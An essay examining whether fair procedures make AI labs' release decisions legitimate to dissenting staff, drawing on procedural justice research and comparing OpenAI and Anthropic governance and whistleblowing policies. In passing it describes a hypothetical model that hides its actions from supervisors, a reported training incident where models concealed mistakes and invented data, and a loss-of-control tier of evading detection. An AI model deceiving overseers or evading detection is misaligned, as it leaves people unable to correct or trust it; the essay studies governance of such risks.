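# Can procedural fairness make AI labs' internal safety decisions legitimate to staff who disagree?

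## What would make a safety decision legitimate to someone who opposes it?

Procedural fairness, often called procedural justice, is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s, first in simulated trials and later in real courts, police work and workplaces. Their central finding, the fair process effect, is that people respond better to a decision when they think the process was fair, even if the decision went against them. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, run internal safety reviews to judge a model's risks and safeguards before they train it further, use it internally or release it. Some employees think that some of these reviews reach the wrong answer, and a few think a wrong answer could be catastrophic. Whether a fair review gives them reason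 to go along is partly a question about psychology and partly one about who has the right to decide.

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher tests a new model and finds that in a small share of runs it hides what it is doing from the people supervising it. She writes a memo against release and gets forty minutes with the release committee, whose members ask good questions. Two days later the committee approves the release anyway.

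### What she might do next

She might agree because the committee's reasons change her mind. She might still think the release is a mistake but accept the decision as settled, because she thinks it was the committee's to make. She might comply without accepting the decision, because she needs the salary or sees no point in a fight, while privately thinking the committee had no right to make it. Or she might resist by refusing to work on the release, resigning in protest, or taking her memo to a regulator or a journalist.

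An employee who opposes a decision but doesn't resist it still turns up for work and helps to ship the model, whether or not she accepts the decision. A lab that counts its resignations and leaks therefore learns something about how much resistance it faces, but very little about how many of the remaining staff accept its decisions. To learn that, someone has to find out what they believe.

The sociologist Max Weber thought that faith in a social order produces steadier conduct than self-interest or habit does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). If that carries over to a lab, a researcher who accepts a safety decision has a reason to keep complying that doesn't depend on pay, unlike one who complies for the salary and may stop when a rival offers more. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues (2015) draw a similar distinction in policing,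 between "willing deference" and the compliance that police departments try to get through surveillance and sanctions, at great expense and with mixed effects. Weber's followers in social science go further and exclude grudging compliance from their idea of authority. As the philosopher Enzo Rossi explains in *Critical Responsiveness* (2024), they hold that people recognise an authority only if they go along with it for reasons other than fear or calculated advantage.

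Real people won't fit these categories neatly. The researcher might accept the committee's right to decide about ordinary releases but not about this one. She might also accept its right to decide here but think the danger is grave enough to justify resisting the decision, so resistance doesn't prove that she rejects the committee's authority.

The standard terms for how unhappy members of an organisation respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving. Hirschman's sense of voice, which includes protest marches, is broader than the one used in research on procedural fairness, where voice means the chance to put one's view to the decision-maker, with or without power over the result. He argued that the possibility of leaving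 affects how people use voice. If leaving is easy, they may not bother to argue. But an organisation has less reason to listen to members who cannot leave, so some possibility of exit may make speaking up worthwhile. A job offer from a rival lab could give the committee a reason to take the researcher's forty minutes seriously, but it could also give her a reason not to ask for them.

Hirschman at first thought that exit was generally no burden, except to the loyal, and that voice usually took time, effort and sometimes money. The 1970 protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings persuaded him that voice is not always a burden. The burdens of exit are also different in a lab. A customer who switches brands no longer has to put up with the bad product. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model stops helping to release it, but she and everyone else still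 live with whatever the model does.

### What counts as a fair procedure

People value a process separately from what they get out of it. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of procedural fairness research (MacCoun, 2005), describes a New Jersey program from the 1980s that sent car-accident negligence claims worth up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration hearings to try to clear the courts. The share of cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would once have taken a deal now chose a hearing, and cases took longer to finish. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money. This is good evidence that people want a hearing, but weaker evidence that a hearing helps them accept losing, and car-accident claims are very different from decisions about dangerous AI models.

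"The result" also means something different here than in workplace research. That research usually contrasts procedural fairness with distributive fairness, which a book chapter titled *Organizational Justice* defines as the fairness of "outcome allocations", such as who gets a raise, a promotion or an office. The researcher thinks the decision is wrong, and that it is unfair mainly to people outside the company, who will bear some of the risk and had no part in the meeting. She isn't asking for a share of anything, so a process that would console someone for a missed promotion may not address her complaint.

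The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who began this line of research, distinguished process control, which is control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is control over the final decision. Parties who bargain with each other keep both. In an idealised adversarial trial, they control their evidence and a judge makes the decision. The researcher is in roughly the same position as a litigant, but with a large difference, because the company that wants to release the model also decides whether to release it.

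In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules a procedure should satisfy for people to think it fair. The definitions in the table follow Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), and the examples come from the invented case.

| Rule | What it requires | What it would mean for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | The committee applies the same risk threshold as it did to the last model, and gives her as good a hearing as it gives the product team |
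| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | Nobody votes whose bonus depends on the launch date |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | The members read her test results, not just her manager's summary, and know how to interpret them |
| Correctability | Opportunities to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | She can appeal, and new evidence can reopen the question after release |
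| Representativeness | A part in the process for those whom the decision affects | The committee considers her concerns and those of people outside the lab |
| Ethicality | Accordance with general standards of fairness and morality | Nobody misleads her about the evidence or threatens her job over the memo |

Several of these rules are harder to satisfy in a lab than they look. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework*, say the bias rule requires acting "without self-interest". Read strictly, that would disqualify anyone who owns shares in the company, which might include the whole committee and the researcher. Correctability is limited because a lab can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one the public has already downloaded, and it can't undo harm already done in either case. For representativeness, Leventhal wanted the concerns of those affected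 to count "in all phases" of the process. If those affected include the general public, a hearing for one employee represents very few of them, although she may well see herself as speaking for the rest.

Accuracy raises a different problem, because it makes fairness depend partly on results. A procedure that regularly produces bad decisions fails the rule, even if the committee runs it politely. So if the researcher is confident that this decision is badly wrong, she has some reason to think the procedure is unfair too. How much reason depends on how often she thinks a good committee would make such a mistake. One bad decision by a committee with a good record needn't reduce her trust much, but a lab that has been releasing frontier models for only a few years has a short record.

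The rules can also conflict. Tyler cites work on criminal sentencing, where some researchers argue that magistrates can fit a punishment to the individual only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. Greater accuracy then means less consistency. Similarly, a lab that uses fixed thresholds treats every model alike but may miss a danger peculiar to a new one. It might catch that danger by judging each model individually, but the researcher would then find it hard to know whether the committee weighed her evidence or bent its standards to meet a launch date.

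Tyler's own later framework is shorter, with four elements. *Procedural Fairness* (2011), a blog post about the courts, lists them as Judges Kevin Burke and Steve Leben presented them to American judges in a 2007 white paper. Voice is the chance to take part by expressing a viewpoint, which the researcher had in her forty minutes. Neutrality combines consistent principles, unbiased decision-makers and openness about how they decide. She has it if the committee tells her what threshold it used and why her results fell short. Respect means that officials treat people with dignity and protect their rights, so nobody rolls their eyes at her memo or quietly moves her to another project. The last element, trustworthy motives, requires that the committee members sincerely try to get the safety question right.

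Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, puts voice and neutrality under the fairness of decision-making, and respect and trust under the fairness of interpersonal treatment. Half the framework, then, is about how the authorities treat people. Leventhal's list has little on that beyond its general appeal to ethics, but it names two things that Tyler's four leave out, accuracy and correctability. The omission could matter a good deal in a lab. A committee of courteous, open and well-meaning people who cannot read the test results, and whose decisions nobody can appeal, might do well on all four elements. (Tyler doesn't think those things are irrelevant: in his 1988 paper, based on interviews with 652 people in Chicago about the police and courts, the quality of decisions and the chance to correct errors both contributed to judgements of fairness.)

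### Believing in a right to decide, and having one

*Procedural Justice*, a short brief on policing, describes the fourth element as "conveying trustworthy motives", which a person can do without having such motives. The judges' white paper describes it slightly differently, as having authorities who are sincerely trying.

"Legitimate" has two meanings. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the people a decision affects, that the decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should defer to it. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right, whatever anyone believes. Rossi separates the question of why people put up with others' power over them, which is mainly for social science, from the question of whether they should, which is mainly for philosophy. Research on procedural fairness addresses the social science question by measuring what people think of a procedure and how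 they behave afterwards.

Suppose the committee in the invented case had agreed to approve the release a week before the researcher came in, and its members asked their good questions for show. If she never found out, she would accept the decision and describe the process as fair, and her answers to any questionnaire would be the same as after a real hearing. But a staged hearing surely does not give a committee whatever right a real one does. A committee can also lose the staff's trust over a false rumour, even though its hearings are honest.

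Evidence of perceived legitimacy cannot establish normative legitimacy without a further premise, either that believing a decision is legitimate makes it so or that the belief is a reliable sign that it is. MacCoun gives a reason to be wary of the second premise, which is that the concern for voice and dignity that helps people cooperate also leaves them open to manipulation and exploitation. He also discusses how far the fair process effect might reflect "false consciousness". Rossi proposes that a belief supporting a hierarchy shouldn't be the product of that same hierarchy, since the powerful would then be judges in their own affairs. His example is a child in a patriarchal family who learns there that "father knows best". Much of what lab staff believe about their safety review presumably comes from the lab. Surveys of current staff will also overstate how legitimate the whole staff found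 the review if the people who trusted it least have already resigned.

The psychology is still relevant to the philosophy. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs would justify it, which requires more than their believing it to be legitimate. In a lab, a survey could establish what standards staff think a release decision ought to meet, but someone would then have to inspect what the committee did to check whether it met them. Rossi thinks that belief in legitimacy can carry normative weight once it has passed his test. Other theories make the right to decide depend on something that no attitude survey measures, such as whether the researcher would do better by following the committee than her own judgement.

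A company's legal rights may not be enough to make its decision legitimate. The lab owns the model, the law may well permit the release, and the researcher signed an employment contract. Those facts probably give the lab a right to direct her work. It is less clear that they give it a right to impose a serious risk on people who signed no contract, which is the part of the decision she objects to.

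Whether procedural fairness can make these decisions legitimate is therefore two questions. The first is whether a fair process leads dissenters who would have resigned, leaked or sullenly complied to accept decisions they still think are wrong. The second is whether it should. A fair hearing might lead the researcher to accept a decision she ought to have resisted, or fail to persuade her when she ought to have deferred.

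## Who decides that a model is safe to release, and how can staff object?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this procedure. It covers only risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the company was still applying it in August.

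### From test results to a decision

Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. High capability requires adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" capability requires them during development. If the group is unsure after the tests, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside evaluators or laboratory studies.

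For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI wants the group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

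All of this is advice to the chief executive or a designated person, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group, which the framework says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint its members for renewable one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who keeps advising against launches therefore depends on the person who wants to launch for reappointment. A suspicious employee would find it hard to rule out that members hold back objections, though the arrangement doesn't show that they do.

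The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand, and employees have no right to appeal a decision to it.

At least one committee member shares the dissenters' worry. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. An employee who shares this fear has some reason to expect that a committee member would take her argument seriously. But Christiano also said that joining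 did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

The Mission Advisory Council's role is less clear. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they address the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee as bodies with "oversight responsibility for safety". They don't explain what the council is. It has no role in the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework or the company's complaints policy, so staff have no route to it under those documents, whatever influence it has.

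### Where one researcher's finding would fit

Suppose the researcher in the invented case, whose model sometimes hid what it was doing from its supervisors, worked at OpenAI. OpenAI includes deception in "Undermining Safeguards", a research category for risks it thinks need more study before it can set thresholds. Only three other areas have thresholds that can delay a release. Her finding would count under the framework only if the model had already reached High or Critical capability in one of those three. OpenAI would then have to show that the model's safeguards were adequate despite the deception. If the model were less capable, the group would have no threshold to apply to her memo, however worrying they found it.

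OpenAI's newest models probably meet that condition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. She could also turn to the Frontier Governance Framework, which treats loss of control as a separate risk and sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Its second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. Under this framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if its remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", so she and the company could easily disagree about whether a model that hides things in a small share of runs meets the second tier.

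In an August 2026 statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among the company's measures for models in internal use. An employee who had objected a year earlier that the thresholds missed this kind of danger would have been at least partly right, but would have had trouble winning the argument under the rules at the time.

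OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability there and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A reasonable argument for this is that holding back a model does less good once an equally dangerous one is available. But it makes the standard depend on what the least careful competitor does, and an employee who accepted an earlier decision because they thought the standard was fixed might feel misled when it is lowered.

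Staff can check these decisions only as far as they can see the relevant information. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI makes no matching promise about the chief executive's reasons, although it says it will publish its reasoning for major releases. The researcher could therefore learn that the advisers had agreed with her and the chief executive had overruled them, but have to wait for the public announcement to find out why.

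She also has no right to a hearing under OpenAI's published procedure. The advisory group reads reports and may consult independent experts, but the procedure doesn't provide for a meeting like her forty minutes with the committee. OpenAI staff may well get such meetings informally, but only at someone's discretion.

### What happens to a complaint

An employee whom those discussions don't satisfy can turn to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. It covers contractors and interns as well as employees, and treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith belief that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

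OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, usually to an investigator from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved, tries to establish whether someone broke a rule, and agrees an outcome with the appropriate manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who complained gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including harassment and retaliation, the company may check on them again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

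OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally. It prefers that staff raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions, because resolving them "can be a high context endeavor". If that fails, staff can go to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts and may take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. It may also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, in which case the decision stays with them. Compliance tells anonymous reporters when the review is over. The policy sets no deadline for this process and requires no check for conflicts of interest, and OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

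There is a decent case for treating the two differently. An investigation establishes whether somebody broke a rule, and a researcher who thinks her colleagues misjudged some test results isn't accusing anyone of that. If every technical disagreement brought in investigators, people would probably disagree less openly. But a deadline or a conflict check doesn't require interrogating colleagues, and both seem at least as useful here as in an expenses case. An objection to a launch loses much of its value on launch day, which in the invented case came soon after the hearing, and an expert who helped approve the model is a poor choice to review a complaint about that approval.

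The more important difference is that the review mostly checks the process: whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, on the basis of sufficient information. If the researcher's test results never reached the Safety Advisory Group, she has a strong complaint. If the group read and discussed them but recommended release anyway, her complaint is probably weak, because the right people had the information and disagreed with her. The channel is therefore better at catching missing evidence than bad judgement. Compliance can still pass a disagreement about judgement upwards, but it decides whether to do so.

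How OpenAI handles a report that it broke its Preparedness Framework may depend on whether the violation was intentional. In the framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" such reports. But the newer complaints policy lists noncompliance with the framework as its first example of an AI safety concern, and these concerns don't get a formal investigation. Intentional violations of AI safety policy count as misconduct, which does get one. So an employee who believes the company skipped a required test may have to claim that someone skipped it on purpose to be sure of a formal investigation, and she is unlikely to know whether that is true when she files the report.

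OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to pause and consider whether it was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". If it was, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is close to asking explicitly for the fair process effect. Good intent corresponds to Tyler's trustworthy motives, and meaningful debate roughly to voice. Sound reasoning, however, concerns the quality of the decision. A researcher who is confident that the release is dangerous will often think the reasoning was unsound, so the test settles very little for her. It works better for someone who thinks the question was close. Both would also need to know what the reasoning was, and for that they depend on the summaries and whatever the company publishes.

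To its credit, the company then invites people to speak up if a decision or process worries them. It also admits that it won't resolve every concern to the employee's "complete satisfaction", which is more honest than promising to.

The policy bans retaliation, including subtler forms such as isolating someone who spoke up. The ban doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management", so if a bad review follows a critical memo, the employee and the company could disagree about whether it was retaliation. Staff may report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the policy points them to the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. The policy lists media leaks as an example of misconduct, with narrow exceptions for staff in the European Union, so the company may discipline the researcher if she goes to a journalist. When it announced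 the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders who raise concerns about AI, reviewed the revised policy and found important progress. It welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the central role for Compliance, which partly answered its worry that the Legal team was too involved and might have conflicts of interest. But it could not tell whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside or outside the company. This matters to a dissenter because insiders usually know the model better, while outsiders usually have less to lose by agreeing with her.

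### Telling the public about a model's misbehaviour

In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for a narrower decision, whether to tell the public that one of its models has misbehaved. It introduced the procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the procedure works.

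Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. A case that is "ready for disclosure" should become public within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve third parties, take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the issue to senior leadership.

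This procedure is in some ways better than the one for safety concerns, because it has target dates and an explicit next step for someone who has lost the argument. OpenAI also says it leans towards disclosure when it isn't sure how much an incident matters, which puts part of the burden of proof on those who would rather keep quiet. But the appeal still goes to the company's own leaders, who have an interest in limiting embarrassing news. Fried and Sabin mention no outsider who could order publication. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no shared disclosure standards.

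The target dates also can't help with behaviour that nobody has noticed or flagged. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard about it. Future delays may be shorter now that a procedure exists.

One of the six resembles the hypothetical researcher's finding. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. She could flag her own finding in the same way, and the public might read about it within a few weeks. That would matter to her, especially if she thinks outsiders have a right to know what risks they face. But publication would not stop the release, and different people may decide on publication and on the launch.

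### Anthropic and the other labs

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, jointly made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who presumably had a large stake in the company's success. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The release didn't need the trust's approval, but the trust would hear about it in time to object.

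This procedure gave staff a larger role than OpenAI's published one does. Anthropic promised to share summaries of its capability and safeguard reports with most staff, whereas OpenAI provides a summary on request. It also promised to seek comments on the reports from internal teams, both to find weaknesses and to inform the two decision-makers. A researcher with a contrary finding would therefore have had a formal chance to present it before the decision was made. In Thibaut and Walker's terms, staff had some process control but no decision control.

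Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection from retaliation. Complaints may well concern the officer, who approved the releases, so the policy also called for a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. Anthropic said it would investigate reported breaches and correct the ones it confirmed. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. All this protects staff who say the company broke its policy, but an employee who says the policy is too weak has no breach to report and is in much the same position as a dissenter at OpenAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy's commitments in February 2026.

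Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that came close to a dangerous capability needed a response plan, which bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve. Council approval is formally a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory recommendation, although the council members were still company insiders.

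Three other companies' 2025 frameworks covered these questions in less detail. Meta's assigned the review of a model's risk to senior decision-makers. Microsoft's let staff raise concerns about the framework through the company's existing complaint channels, anonymously if they wished. xAI's referred to protections for employees who report imminent public safety threats to government agencies.

Outsiders have had trouble comparing AI companies' complaint procedures because companies have often kept them private. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Another company's unpublished policy may be better than OpenAI's, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't check.

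The table compares the published procedures with Leventhal's six rules. "Not public" means that the documents described above don't settle the point.

| Rule | OpenAI: release decisions | OpenAI: safety concerns | Anthropic: policy of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Published thresholds, with room to lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker | No deadline; standard for "sufficient information" not public | Published thresholds |
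| Bias suppression | Chief executive decides and appoints the advisers; conflict rules not public | Conflict checks not public, though misconduct cases have them | Chief executive and a senior officer decide; complaints about the officer can go to the board |
| Accuracy | Tests and written reports; outside experts optional | Experts consulted; whether they are outsiders not public | Internal teams comment on the reports; some outside expert input |
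| Correctability | Board can reverse a decision; staff have no right of appeal | Compliance can send a concern as high as the board's committee | Company corrects confirmed breaches; any staff appeal against a release not public |
| Representativeness | Staff can request summaries but have no right to a hearing | Any staff member or contractor can raise a concern | Staff receive summaries, and internal teams can comment before the decision |
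| Ethicality | Company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases | Ban on retaliation; anonymous reports allowed | Protection from retaliation; limits on non-disparagement agreements |

Both companies' procedures are weakest on bias suppression. People who run the business make the final decision, and bodies more removed from the business can review or object, but the company doesn't need their agreement. Outside evaluators with regular access could reduce this weakness, though the same people would still decide. Representativeness is also weak, because everyone with a formal role in these procedures is an employee, a contractor, a director, a trustee or an expert whom the company chose to consult. The researcher is objecting largely on behalf of people outside the lab, who depend on one of these participants to speak for them.

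## Does a fair process make people accept decisions they oppose?

AI labs' published procedures let some staff contribute evidence or comments before a release, but executives make the decision. The early experiments on procedural fairness, which Thibaut and Walker reported in a 1975 book, compared two kinds of trial in which the parties also leave the decision to someone else. In an adversarial trial, each side's own lawyer presents the evidence that helps that side, while in an inquisitorial trial, the court takes charge of the evidence. The main difference for the parties is therefore in process control, which is their control over how the evidence is presented.

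A 1978 experiment by LaTour made this kind of comparison. Ninety-nine male students each played the president of a company on trial. In some trials the participants chose two lawyers, and in others the court appointed one lawyer to represent both sides. LaTour also varied who won. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, students who lost with the shared lawyer gave an average rating of only 1.45 on one nine-point scale. Students who lost in a two-lawyer trial gave higher ratings. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), this early work generally found that people think a procedure is fairer if it lets them express their views and argue their case, even when they get a poor result.

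But students who lose a mock trial go home no worse off, and they can rate the procedure as fair without having to live with its result. Workplaces provide a harder test, because employees can respond to a decision by stealing, slacking off or leaving.

### A pay cut at two factories

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, describes an American manufacturer that lost two large contracts and cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Greenberg chose at random which plant would get a careful explanation. At that plant, the company president met with staff for about ninety minutes, showed charts of the company's cash flow, explained that the cut would prevent layoffs, and spent an hour answering questions, expressing regret in each answer. At the other plant, a vice president took about fifteen minutes, gave few reasons, and offered to answer one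 or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. A third plant kept its normal pay.

During the ten-week pay cut, 8.9% of stock went missing without explanation at the plant with the brief announcement, 5.7% at the plant with the president's careful announcement, and 3.7% at the plant with no cut. These rates did not differ significantly between plants before or after the cut. Twelve of the 52 workers who got the brief announcement resigned during the cut, compared with one at the plant with the careful announcement.

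These differences are large and concern what people actually did, which makes the study unusually valuable. But Greenberg had only one plant in each condition, so he couldn't rule out unmeasured differences between the plants. The announcements also differed in several ways at once, including how much detail they gave, how much regret they expressed and how senior the speaker was. Neither group of workers had any say in the cut, so the study tests explanation and respect but provides little evidence about voice.

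It is also unclear whether the better-informed workers still opposed the pay cut once it had been explained. In questionnaires, they rated their pay as no less fair during the cut than before it, so they may have come to think the cut was reasonable. The researcher in the invented case heard the committee's reasons for releasing the model, or at least its questions, and still thinks the release is a mistake. If the careful explanation worked by changing workers' minds, the result is weak evidence that people who still disagree would accept a decision.

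Greenberg got a similar result in a 1993 laboratory experiment, where differences between factories couldn't explain it. He paid 102 students to do a clerical task and gave them a chance to take more money than he owed them. Brockner and Wiesenfeld report that students stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair.

### Managers who carry out someone else's plan

Senior managers in large companies are probably more like lab staff than factory workers are, since they know things that head office doesn't and have to carry out its decisions anyway. In *Procedural Justice, Attitudes, and Subsidiary Top Management Compliance*, Kim and Mauborgne (1993) studied the top managers of multinationals' subsidiaries, using data from two points in time. Managers who thought head office made its strategic decisions fairly were more likely to comply with them. These managers were also more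 committed, trusted head office more, and were more satisfied with the results, which accounted for part of the relationship but not all of it. The relationship was stronger in global industries than in "multidomestic" ones, where companies compete largely country by country.

*A Procedural Justice Model of Strategic Decision Making* lists five principles of a fair process, including two-way communication between head office and the subsidiaries. The hypothetical researcher had two-way communication in her forty minutes with the committee.

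Brockner and Wiesenfeld also review a 1995 experiment by Korsgaard and colleagues that more closely tests whether people accept decisions they oppose. In it, 109 middle and upper-level managers worked on a strategy in 20 teams. Some team leaders decided in line with members' preferences and others against them. Some leaders also showed that they were paying attention, for example by taking notes and rephrasing what members had said. This attention affected members' commitment to the decision more when the leader had decided against their preferences. Because this was an exercise, the managers presumably did not have to carry out strategies they disliked.

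Results from regulated organisations are less encouraging. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, asked chief executives about a regulator's enforcement process and compared their answers with changes in their organisations' compliance. Of several aspects of fairness, including consistency, impartiality and the chance to correct mistakes, only the executives' sense of control over the process was significantly related to improved compliance. Satisfaction was more strongly related to fairness than to the regulator's actual decisions, so executives can apparently be satisfied with the process without changing how they run their organisations.

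### How large the effect is, and for whom

Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, combined 183 studies of fairness at work. They found that the different kinds of fairness correlate moderately to highly with each other, but that each separately helps explain people's overall judgements of fairness. Their meta-analysis and others also found moderate to strong correlations between fairness and trust. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, used 493 samples to test whether employees repay fair treatment as they would a favour, and whether fair treatment works by changing how they feel.

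With that many samples, there isn't much doubt that fairness is associated with employees' attitudes. It is much harder to estimate how much a fair process affects people who have just lost an argument, because employees who rate their company's procedures in a survey may never have opposed the decisions they are rating. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis of their own because the studies they reviewed measured reactions as different as theft and organisational commitment. A single average of these would be hard to interpret.

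They did find that a fair process usually made the most difference to people who got a bad result, across 45 samples that included laid-off workers, bank staff, litigants and students. The scores below are invented, and show how far employees accept a decision on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Employees who wanted the decision | Employees who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair process | 8 | 6 |
| Unfair process | 7 | 3 |

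A fair process raises scores by one point among employees who wanted the decision and by three among those who opposed it. Opponents therefore score two points below supporters after a fair process, compared with four points below after an unfair one.

Averages like these can also hide the people a lab would worry about most. An average score of 6 could come from ten opponents who each score 6, or from eight who score 7 and two who score 2. In the second case, the lab has improved matters for most of its dissenters, but the two who scored 2 may be the most likely to resign or call a journalist.

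In 1994, Greenberg studied 732 clerical employees at a financial company that banned smoking at work. He found that thorough information and a sensitive manner increased acceptance of the ban most among the heavier smokers, who had the most to lose.

The pattern isn't universal. Some of the studies Brockner and Wiesenfeld count as support found it on only a few measures. In one study of employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, five of 18 possible interactions between process and outcome were significant. Several other studies found no interaction, including a 1974 experiment by Thibaut and Walker's own group, and a few found the reverse on some measures. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also considered whether the rating scales might have produced the pattern. In LaTour's mock trials, students who won with the shared lawyer averaged 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, so a fairer process could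 barely raise their scores. But ratings that high were rare among winners in the other studies, and the pattern still appeared, so the scales are probably not the main explanation.

Earlier work that they cite found another difference, which seems more important for legitimacy. The result affects people's satisfaction with a decision more than the process does, but the process has more effect on their opinion of the institution that made it. The researcher might therefore stay just as unhappy about the release but think better of the committee. That may be enough if the lab mainly wants her to accept the committee's right to decide.

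### Why a fair process might work

Self-interest is one possible reason people accept decisions they oppose when the process is fair. Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want good results for themselves, and a fair process gives them reason to expect good results in the long run even if they lose today. Brockner and Wiesenfeld illustrate this with a study of 173 salaried employees during a year-long pay freeze. Half attended workshops that gave them evidence that management had decided fairly. Among those who attended, hardship from the freeze was unrelated to trust in the company or commitment to it, while among the others the relationship was strong.

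If this explanation is right, the researcher should accept a loss as long as she expects to win often enough in future. She should lose patience if she keeps losing, even if the hearings are polite. She should not accept a release that she thinks could do enormous and irreversible harm, because later wins wouldn't make up for it.

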